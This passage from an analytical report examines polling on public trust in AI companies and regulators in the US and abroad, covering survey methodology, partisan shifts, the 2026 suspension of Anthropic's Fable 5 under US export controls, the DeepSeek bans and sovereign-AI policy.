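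People's knowledge of AI itself is limited too. In March 2026, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. The way pollsters record answers can make this harder to see. Pew Research Center (2025) combined "don't know" answers on the phone with refusals and with questions left blank online, although someone who refuses to answer may have a firm opinion.

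### Comparing countries

Surveys in several languages raise a further problem. French *confiance* and German *Vertrauen*, for example, both cover what English divides into trust and confidence. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. In a simple model,

answer = a + b × trust

where a is how generously people in a country rate things in general, and b is how strongly their answers respond to real trust. Suppose that real trust is 5 in two countries and b is 1 in both, but a is 0 in one and 2 in the other. The average answers are then 5 and 7, although trust is the same.

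Comparing averages makes sense only if a and b are the same in both countries, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance. If only b is the same, researchers can still compare changes in trust, as long as a stays constant over time in each country. To test whether a and b match, researchers need to ask several questions. If Canadians and Nigerians who rate a company similarly overall still differ sharply on whether it is "honest", people in the two countries probably use that word differently. Researchers can also have everyone rate the same fictional company first, to see how generously people in each country rate.

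Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, come from one question asked in 28 countries, so the first of these tests can't be done with them. Net trust was 80 in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Nigerians may well trust ChatGPT more than Canadians do, but these figures don't show how much more. Changes within one country are somewhat more reliable evidence. Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 11 points in Indonesia and fell by 1.4 in the United States.

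People living under authoritarian rule may also hide their opinions. A question about ChatGPT is probably safe to answer in most countries, but a question about how the security services use AI may not be. A survey could therefore overstate trust in the respondents' own government while measuring trust in a foreign firm fairly accurately, which would make the firm look worse by comparison.

Researchers sometimes use a list experiment to measure opinions that people may not want to reveal. They give one group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to use AI fairly". People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group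 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 2,000 people were asked directly.

### Distrust and continued use

Americans increasingly use AI while expressing little trust in it or the companies behind it. According to Morning Consult, the share who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while net trust in AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5. One might conclude that people don't mean the distrust they express, and that their behaviour shows what they really think.

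That conclusion goes too far, partly because the people who use chatbots may not be the people who distrust AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of adults used chatbots and 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. At least 8% of adults must therefore have done both, though the overlap is probably larger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48% of daily users.

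Using AI may also require very little trust. In Fathom's 2025 survey, the most common personal use by far was asking questions for general information, where a wrong answer often does little harm. And 58% of people said they were likely to come across AI in search engines, where they may not have chosen to use it.

Acting on AI's advice without checking it is better evidence of trust. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll in which 58% of people who used AI several times a day said they had done this in the past week. The figure is still self-reported, and it concerns trust in the product rather than the company. Someone who trusts a chatbot's recipes may still distrust the company's plans for recipe writers' jobs.

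### What a good measure needs

A good survey question names a particular state or firm. Even a product and its maker can get different answers. Morning Consult found that Americans' net trust was 18 in ChatGPT but only 9 in OpenAI. The question should also name a task and a risk, as in "How much do you trust OpenAI to warn your country's health ministry promptly if its AI finds a dangerous flaw in hospital software, even if the warning would embarrass the company?" Respondents should be able to answer "don't know" and should be asked separately whether they have heard of the company.

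Pollsters then need to repeat the question, preferably with the same people. Fathom put trust in companies developing AI at 50% in both 2024 and 2025, but its report *AI Governance*, based on a survey in early 2026, puts it at 61%. Trust in independent experts also rose by 15 points in about five months, and trust in federal agencies by 9. Meanwhile, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Fathom may have surveyed a different mix of people, since the share using AI at least weekly rose from 48% to nearly two-thirds, according to Axios. Annenberg avoids most of this problem by interviewing the same people again.

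Researchers should compare survey answers with what people do when they have a choice and something to lose. When a health ministry could buy from another supplier, giving an AI firm maps of its hospital networks is stronger evidence of trust than subscribing to the firm's service. If officials say they trust the firm but withhold the maps, their survey answers probably overstate their trust.

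## Whom people trust to run and oversee AI in their own country

Most people want somebody to supervise powerful AI, but many of them doubt the governments and companies that would have to do it. The evidence for this is strongest in the United States, where pollsters have asked the same people to name an institution they would trust, and many did not name one.

### RAND's list and "none of the above"

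Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or higher on a scale up to 10, and 48% answered 10. The researchers then asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options, in random order, were a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

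"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one, and some of their own statistics support this interpretation. For each extra point of importance that people gave to American leadership in AI, the odds of choosing each of the other options rather than "none of the above" were 18% to 31% higher. Many of the people who chose "none of the above" may therefore simply have cared less about who leads in AI.

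The list of options included "none of the above" but not "don't know", so someone who had thought hard and trusted none of the candidates had to give the same answer as someone who had never thought about it. For each extra point of importance people gave to oversight, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership were 23% higher and their odds of choosing the US government 12% higher, but their odds of choosing private firms were 9% lower. Some people who want close supervision apparently prefer "none of the above" to a company. That answer probably mixes indifference with distrust, and one question can't separate them.

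Among people who gave a substantive answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues find this striking because the same respondents badly wanted the United States to win. 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so their worry about China was probably not about AI in particular.

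The two sets of answers conflict less than they seem to. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, with the US government issuing the licences and a consortium of American firms running the data centres. Only the multinational option implies sharing control with foreigners, so adding the two partnerships together overstates Americans' willingness to share it. The estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government were also about half as high for someone who rated American leadership at 10 as for an otherwise similar person who rated it at 0. Respondents may also have pictured a multinational partnership led by America. In the Axios poll, support for international cooperation fell when it meant ceding American control.

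Only 43% of Americans were confident that government and technology companies could work together effectively to regulate AI (Fathom, 2025), so the public-private partnership may also be popular because people like the alternatives less.

Sargent and colleagues present the question as one about oversight, but its wording is about managing and operating AI, so respondents are choosing a holder more than an overseer. Someone could reasonably want a consortium to run the most powerful systems and Congress to police the consortium, but their answer would show only who they want to run the systems.

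### Seven countries choose between rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking about overseers. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

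Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly 56% against 44%. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls these figures towards 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, a government proposal beat a technology firms' proposal about 53% of the time. Appearing first on the screen helped a proposal more, since people chose the first one 56% of the time regardless of content. The preference for government was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first. It averaged only about 3 points overall, so it must have been close to zero in the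 first topic. People may have formed their opinions as they went along, but they did not show a deep conviction that governments should be in charge.

The results also varied by country. The table shows them alongside the share of people who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Those figures come from an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in March and April 2025, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

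| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Support for regulating AI (1–7) | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |
| Britain | 39% | 5.54 | Government | International |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | Firms, slightly | International |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 | Government | International |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
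| India | 65% | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |
| China | No figure | 5.59 | Government | National |

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers see less need for international rules, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rule-making because their states are less able to regulate complex technology. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. The Indian results are also uncertain because only 5% of the sample had little education, so some of those respondents count for as much as 17 ordinary ones. Without this weighting, Indians prefer government too.

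People's preference for safety depends on what they have to give up for it. In a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, 58% of people across the countries surveyed thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% thought it more important to protect industries through regulation. The question mentioned medicine, which is more attractive than "technological innovation" in general, and asked about protecting industries, which get less sympathy than people under threat.

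In the six countries in the table with both figures, people tend to support regulation more where they trust their government less to do it. Americans and Britons, the least trusting, prefer government rules to company rules, whereas Indians and South Africans, the most trusting, have no clear preference. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted regulation because they trusted the regulator. However, six countries are too few to establish anything, and people in different countries use 7-point scales differently.

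The evidence on individuals is better. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within each country and found that those with more trust in government were no more or less likely to think that AI requires regulation. Trust in technology firms made no clear difference either. People who thought AI was risky, and people who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without supporting a particular regulator. But with 14,000 respondents, they would probably have noticed a strong relationship. In an older American survey of 2,000 people, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), trust in the bodies that would build and manage AI also did not predict whether people supported developing it.

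### Levels and trends

Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia. The United States had the lowest figure, 31%, just below Japan and Hungary. Part of the gap may reflect enthusiasm for AI, since Southeast Asians are also among the most optimistic about the technology.

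The American figure depends on the question. In a Pew survey that same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Stanford HAI reports that nearly as many, 43%, trusted the European Union to do so. Americans evidently don't trust only their own institutions, which makes RAND's multinational result a little easier to believe.

Pew later asked Americans how much confidence they had in government and in companies. The table below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the percentage who had little or none. The figures for each party include people who lean towards it.

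| Little or no confidence in... | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Overall, doubt about the government rose by 5 points, and doubt about companies did not change. But doubt about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The presidency had passed from a Democrat in 2024 to a Republican by February 2026. Doubt about companies also rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, but by less. Many Americans may have come to see the AI companies as allies of the new administration, or may have expected it to be less strict with them.

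Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. The share of Americans with at least some trust rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The drop was larger among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share of this age group who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%.

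Younger people may also have overtaken older ones in worrying about the speed of AI. In a survey of all adults that the polling centre AP-NORC published in October 2026, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In an earlier Fox News poll of registered voters, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. The two samples differ, so the shift may be less clear than these results suggest.

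In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). While 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in spring 2026, voters trusted neither party to deal with AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026). In 2025, RAND's respondents wanted to win the AI race with China, but slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to prioritise that competition, which came well behind keeping AI under human control.

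### Distrust of AI or distrust of everything

Americans' low trust in those who run and oversee AI could be specific to AI, or it could reflect what they now think about government and business in general. A good record on AI might reduce distrust that is specific to AI, but people who distrust government in general might still distrust a regulator with a perfect record.

Most of the evidence on government favours the general explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the government lost the confidence of 20% of Democrats and won back that of 9% of Republicans. A change of president easily explains this shift, whereas it is hard to see how developments in AI could. Fox News also found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had stayed roughly constant since 2023 even though AI had changed enormously. In the 2019 survey, years before most Americans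 had used a chatbot, they already had only low to moderate trust in the institutions that might manage AI. Trust varied between institutions, however, and university researchers did comparatively well, with half the public expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, although the presidency didn't change hands and Republicans had no partisan reason to turn against business. Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI also fell, with a similar fall in their opinion of AI itself. Young people were already wary of AI companies in the RAND survey, where Millennials' odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were nearly eight times Generation Z's. AI is among the most distrusted categories in Morning Consult's brand data, which suggests that Americans don't distrust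 all businesses equally. They also distinguish between AI companies. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans' net trust in Google's Gemini rose by six points over a year, while net trust in xAI fell by 5.5.

None of this is conclusive. Young people may have become more negative about business in general during the same year, and partisanship clearly affects opinions of companies too. A better test would be to ask the same people how far they trust the government to regulate AI, medicines and banks, and how far they trust AI firms, drug firms and banks to behave. If they trusted the government equally little on all three, their distrust would have little to do with AI. On the existing evidence, distrust of the government as an AI regulator is mostly ordinary political distrust, while more of the distrust of AI companies is about AI itself.

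*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes two separate crises of confidence, one in the technology and one in the institutions responsible for it. This fits the polls fairly well. Rose, who works at IBM, argues that consulting the public could ease both, but consultation seems better suited to the first, because a citizen who has helped to write an AI policy may still expect a president from the other party to ignore it.

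### Wanting an overseer one doesn't trust

Most Americans want the government involved in overseeing AI, despite widespread distrust. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If Pew's figure of 67% with little or no confidence in government regulation still held that autumn, at least 47% of Americans must have held both views. Rutgers University found in August 2026 that 59% favoured stricter government oversight. In another survey, from 2025, 41% worried that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI. More than a third weren't sure, but people who feared too little regulation outnumbered those who feared too much in every state.

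Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, concluded from a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints.

The acceptance threshold, (L + u) / (G + L), shows why this is reasonable. Suppose somebody values a competent regulator at 10, an incompetent one at −5, and unregulated AI at −3. The threshold is (5 − 3) / (10 + 5), or about 13%. Someone with these values who thinks the government has only a one-in-three chance of regulating AI well should still want it to try. The more people fear unregulated AI, the less they need to trust the regulator, which may be why perceived risk predicted support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's data but trust in government did not.

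Support of this kind is weaker than legitimacy, because someone can prefer a bad regulator to none without believing that it has any right to rule. Some Americans do seem to believe the government has that right, since more of them want the federal government to lead on regulating AI than trust it with decisions about AI. The polls don't show how many people hold each view, and the difference may not matter much until a regulator does something unpopular, such as blocking a model that millions of people want to use. People who merely preferred the regulator to nothing have less reason to comply with a decision they dislike than people who think it is entitled to decide.

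American voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing it, but no institution had majority support to oversee it: 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who preferred government were split among three options.

A regulator under the president's control would find it especially hard to keep the public's trust. Few voters want the president to regulate AI, and Pew's figures suggest that such a regulator would lose the confidence of one party's supporters and regain the other's whenever the presidency passed between parties. A firm that passed the same safety inspection under a president from each party might therefore reassure a different party's supporters each time. Under either president, the result might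 reassure few of the 67% who have little or no confidence in government regulation.

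## How foreign publics and governments judge the United States, China and their AI firms

Foreigners have no vote in the United States or China, but they buy AI services, and their governments can ban a product or fund a rival. Much of what they think of the two countries and their firms seems to have little to do with AI.

### Trust in regulators across 25 countries

Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, and 3,605 Americans, how far they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians, the result for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, so Hungary counts as much as India despite its smaller population. The table adds details from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

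| Regulator | Trust it (median) | Don't trust it (median) | Most trusting | Least trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | India (89%), Indonesia (74%), Israel (72%) | Greece (22%) |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Includes Germany and the Netherlands (about 70%) | Includes Mexico, Argentina and Brazil (about a third or fewer) |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya (60% or more) | Includes most of Europe |
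| China | 27% | 60% | Includes Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | Includes Japan (7%) and the United States (13%) |

The EU does well partly because nine of the 25 countries belong to it, but the median in the other countries was 48%. None of the leading AI firms is European, so the EU mostly regulates foreign systems, which outsiders may find less threatening than a government regulating its own firms. The low figures in Latin America count against this explanation, since Brazilians have no more reason than Nigerians to fear European AI.

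Pew's question does not cover whether a government would consider foreigners' interests when regulating AI, which matters a lot to foreigners. A government could regulate AI effectively for its own citizens and ignore everyone else, so someone in Nairobi who says they trust the United States to regulate AI may mean only that American officials are competent.

Opinions also differ greatly within countries. In Spain, 45% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 21% on the left. In Australia the gap was 53% to 15%. These gaps probably reflect what people think of America more than what they know about its AI regulation. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe tend to trust the United States more, and the EU less, than other Europeans do. Only 43% of Alternative for Germany supporters trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other Germans.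 Age matters most for trust in China, which 54% of younger Spaniards trusted but only 21% of those aged 50 and over, although older people in several countries were also more likely to be unsure.

### Opinions of the country come first

Pew's other results support this. In every country outside the United States, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of them did, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The Turkish figures for China were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who disliked it.

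If each group's level of trust stays the same, we can work out what happens when a country becomes less popular. With F as the percentage of Turks who view the United States favourably, and everyone else treated as unfavourable,

trust in US regulation of AI = 12 + 0.45 × F

so each 10-point fall in America's popularity would reduce trust in its regulation of AI by 4.5 points. American AI policy need not change at all for this to happen.

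The calculation assumes that people who come to dislike the United States adopt the opinions of those who already disliked it, which may be too simple. Some people may also dislike the United States because of its technology companies, and others may tend to trust everybody. Pew found that people who were mainly excited about AI generally trusted all four regulators more. In Brazil, 58% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of people who were mainly concerned. So correlations alone can't establish that a government's unrelated conduct reduces trust in how it handles AI.

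Turnbull-Dugarte, Grahn and colleagues (2025), in *Reactions to US liberal democratic decay*, have better evidence for the first step of that argument, that conduct at home changes opinion abroad. On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion while interviewers for the EU's Eurobarometer were partway through a survey of 35 European countries. The paper compares the 32,080 people interviewed before and after the news. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the ruling is the most likely reason for any difference between them. Before the ruling, 44% thought things in the United States were going in the right direction. Afterwards the figure was 5 points lower. It fell by 7 points among people on the left and 2 among those on the right. A draft of the ruling had leaked in May, so some people had probably reacted already and the full effect may have been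 larger.

They then ran an experiment with 2,993 people in Britain. Some read an invented news article in which the president or the Supreme Court restricted protests or repealed same-sex marriage. These readers were 3 points less likely than other participants to think the United States was going in the right direction, and 2 points less likely to think it shared British values. They were no more afraid than other participants that the same things would happen in Britain. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the readers saw less integrity in the United States.

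It is much less clear whether this made them less willing to cooperate. The researchers asked participants to choose three of eight countries as priorities for new trade deals. The United States was chosen by 48% of those who had read no article and 44% of those who had. On the main ranking measure, chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed about 11% of the time. For articles about minority rights the figure was 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues write in their abstract that these events undermine willingness to collaborate, a stronger claim than their results justify. They also cite an earlier study by Goldsmith and colleagues in which news of democratic decline made foreigners like the United States less but did not consistently change their support for particular American policies.

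A single event like the abortion ruling would have little effect on trust in American AI policy. If a 5-point fall in "right direction" meant a 5-point fall in popularity, trust would fall by about 2 points under the Turkish formula. But Europeans' opinion of the United States has since fallen much further. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, 58% of people in the EU no longer see Washington as a trustworthy partner. The share who call the United States Europe's most valuable ally has dropped by 20 points since 2024, to 31%. Pew interviewed people in the first months of President Trump's second term, so its figures for Europe probably overstate how much Europeans trust American AI regulation now.

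China has gained little from this. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) found that nearly three in four people in the EU want the EU to "go its own way" after decades of close cooperation with the United States. It also found that Europeans remain deeply sceptical of China and want to depend on it less. In an earlier poll of nine EU countries, 55% wanted to keep the same distance from both powers, 20% preferred to align with the United States and 4% with China (The Star, *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China*, 2025).

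### Opinions of the firms

People abroad don't always trust the AI they consider most capable. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States on AI capability. But respondents trusted their own country's models most and Japan's second, with America's just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Japan has no company among the leaders in AI, so people who chose its models were probably thinking of Japan more than of any particular model.

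In that poll, only 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model. But in a POLITICO survey of six large EU countries, about 84% did not trust American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93% did not trust Chinese ones (O'Regan, 2026, *8 in 10 Europeans don’t trust US, Chinese firms with data*). Unlike POLITICO's survey, Public First's poll included Nigeria, India and Indonesia, where people are much keener on AI. It also asked about models, whereas POLITICO's question mentioned personal data and asked about companies, which people may trust less than their products.

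At least 77% of POLITICO's respondents must have distrusted both American and Chinese companies, since 84% and 93% add up to 177%. Fear of the Chinese state therefore can't explain most of their distrust. Many Europeans may believe that big technology companies misuse data wherever the companies are based.

### The firm, its government and the law

A foreign customer can be let down in two ways. The firm may do harm for its own reasons, or its government may want to do harm and make the firm help. The second requires both a hostile government and a law or some other lever that works on the firm. Suppose the chance that the firm does harm on its own is f, the chance that its government wants to do harm is g, and the chance that the government could make the firm go along is c. If these are independent, the customer's trust that it will come to no harm is

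p = (1 − f)(1 − gc)

The figures below are invented. The acceptance threshold in the earlier starting case was 80%.

| Situation | f | g | c | Trust (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good firm, strong legal power | 5% | 20% | 90% | 78% |
| Perfect firm, same government | 0% | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| Perfect firm, more hostile government | 0% | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| Fairly good firm, weak legal power | 5% | 20% | 10% | 93% |

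In the third case, the customer would reject the firm however well it behaved. In the fourth, the customer readily accepts an imperfect firm because its government has little power over it. Distrusting a government is also different from distrusting its legal power, since a customer can think well of the present administration and still worry about giving the next one leverage.

The 2013 surveillance disclosures had already led foreigners to see the American government's power over American firms as a way to obtain their data. In June 2026, the government used that power to cut off a service. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including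 Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off the models for every customer, including Americans.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. It described the problem as narrow. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls and that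 access began to return on 1 July.

This episode was mild in some respects. It lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a model that can find software vulnerabilities is a legitimate concern. Nothing suggests that Washington was trying to coerce anyone. But a health ministry that used Fable 5 to check hospital software would have lost access to it overnight, through no fault of its own or Anthropic's. Such a ministry should now put c close to 100% for any American firm.

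The order also made no exception for allies, and treated British and Japanese officials like any other foreign nationals. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a limited set of users, so a foreign government that wanted the model already needed the company's approval. It now needs the US government's approval as well.

### Bans on DeepSeek

The restrictions on DeepSeek also had different targets. The Chinese firm's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and within days Italy's data protection authority ordered the firm to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The dispute was largely with the firm, and a more cooperative one might have avoided it. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February, but they resumed in April after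 DeepSeek revised its privacy terms.

Other governments were worried about Beijing. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks, citing security. When the Czech government banned it from public administration in July 2025, it pointed out that a Chinese company has to cooperate with the Chinese state, which could give Beijing access to data on servers in China. DeepSeek would still have that obligation if it changed its privacy terms.

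Most of these measures were narrow, and ordinary Australians could still use the app. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, a cautious organisation can also run them on its own computers without sending data to China. That removes much of the Chinese government's legal power over the data, though the organisation still has to trust that DeepSeek didn't build anything harmful into the model. It also protects the organisation from suddenly losing access, a protection that customers of closed American models don't have.

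### Sovereign AI

Many governments want "sovereign AI" that no foreign government can switch off. The term usually means some combination of data centres on home soil, domestic cloud companies and home-grown models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. India, Japan and Singapore are backing domestic infrastructure and models, and Canada plans to rely less on American suppliers. President Macron of France has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and money in a "third way".

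The public seems to approve of AI sovereignty, which 76% call important, according to *Radar Pulse* by FGS Global, a communications consultancy. FGS polled 7,052 people in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and interviewed 39 senior leaders and experts. Camille Putois, a partner at FGS, presented the main results in the French magazine Le Grand Continent in October 2026, in an article titled *L'IA a gagné les marchés, mais elle est en train de perdre l'opinion mondiale* ("AI has won the markets but is losing world opinion").

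The 76% figure needs some caution. FGS's online summary gives neither the question nor the dates of the interviews. The figure includes Americans, who already have more AI sovereignty than anyone else, and respondents could call something important without having to give anything up for it. FGS also advises businesses with a stake in AI on how to handle public opinion, so it has a reason to find the public "persuadable", as it did.

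Other polls found similar views, though respondents were less sure once cost and feasibility came up. In an EU survey, 82% wanted to reduce dependence on technology from outside the EU, but only 58% would switch to a European provider at a slightly higher cost (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*). Almost two-thirds of Europeans in a YouGov poll liked the idea of replacing American services, but they were divided on whether it was realistic (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). Most people in the Public First poll who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

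Businesses are even more reluctant. After the Fable 5 cut-off, the sociologist Francesca Musiani said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European companies were still putting productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Thales, a French defence company, and Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, both signed partnerships with Google Cloud in May. These deals show that both companies were willing to work with an American provider, but not how companies reacted to the cut-off, which came in June.

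### How much of this is industrial policy?

Governments have long wanted to create technology companies at home, and distrust of foreigners gives them a popular reason to subsidise those companies. If distrust were the main motive, we would expect governments to protect their most sensitive systems first and to accept any supplier that a hostile state could not control. If the main motive were economic, we would expect them to favour domestic companies over trusted foreign ones and to spend money wherever they saw a chance of growth.

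The DeepSeek bans seem to reflect distrust rather than protectionism. Australia had no rival chatbot industry to protect, and it banned the app only on government devices, where a leak would do the most harm. Banning it for everyone would have been a better way to keep out a competitor.

The EU's programme looks much more like industrial policy. Its AI Continent Action Plan dates from April 2025, 14 months before the Fable 5 order, and is meant to mobilise €200 billion. About €150 billion of that would come from more than 60 European companies, according to TechTarget's *The €200B gamble*, and companies rarely invest that much without expecting a profit. The EU also wants European businesses to adopt AI faster, which has little to do with who controls AI. The plan includes five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and the suppliers of such chips are overwhelmingly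 American or Chinese. American export controls can apply to chips as well as models, so Europe would still depend on Washington, but for chips instead of models.

Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, reports on a study by the French think tank Digital New Deal of 25 national AI strategies. The study found most countries "structurally dependent" on foreign chips, cloud services and models despite huge investments, and recommended that they manage this dependence rather than try to end it. GZERO Media cites an estimate that European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over ten years, about 30% of the EU's budget for the period.

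In Denmark, distrust of the United States has an obvious cause. A researcher told Euronews (2026) that American threats against Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, had prompted public campaigning for digital sovereignty. Yet the government has no industrial plan behind it and has so far set aside only 80 million kroner over four years to reduce dependence on large technology companies. Euronews converts this to €6.96 million, although at the usual exchange rate it is nearer €11 million. Either amount is tiny for a national technology programme.

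The public's idea of sovereignty may also be partly economic. FGS Global found that over half of Americans, and significant numbers of Europeans and Japanese, are comfortable with foreign technology if the companies localise, pay taxes, hire locally and invest in communities. Meeting these conditions would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because an American company would still have had to obey the order even if it employed many people and paid all its taxes abroad.

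Distrust and industrial policy can, however, reinforce each other. As with Galileo, the promise of jobs and tax revenue can turn a modest doubt about a foreign supplier into a decision to refuse it. On the present evidence, industrial ambition explains most of the spending in the largest programmes, and distrust helps governments justify it. Distrust better explains bans that apply only to government devices and rules on where sensitive data may go. A government that really feared an American cut-off could start with something cheaper than a gigafactory, such as a tested plan for running its hospitals on a model whose weights it already has.

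## What the CIA's vaccination ruse did to trust in Pakistan

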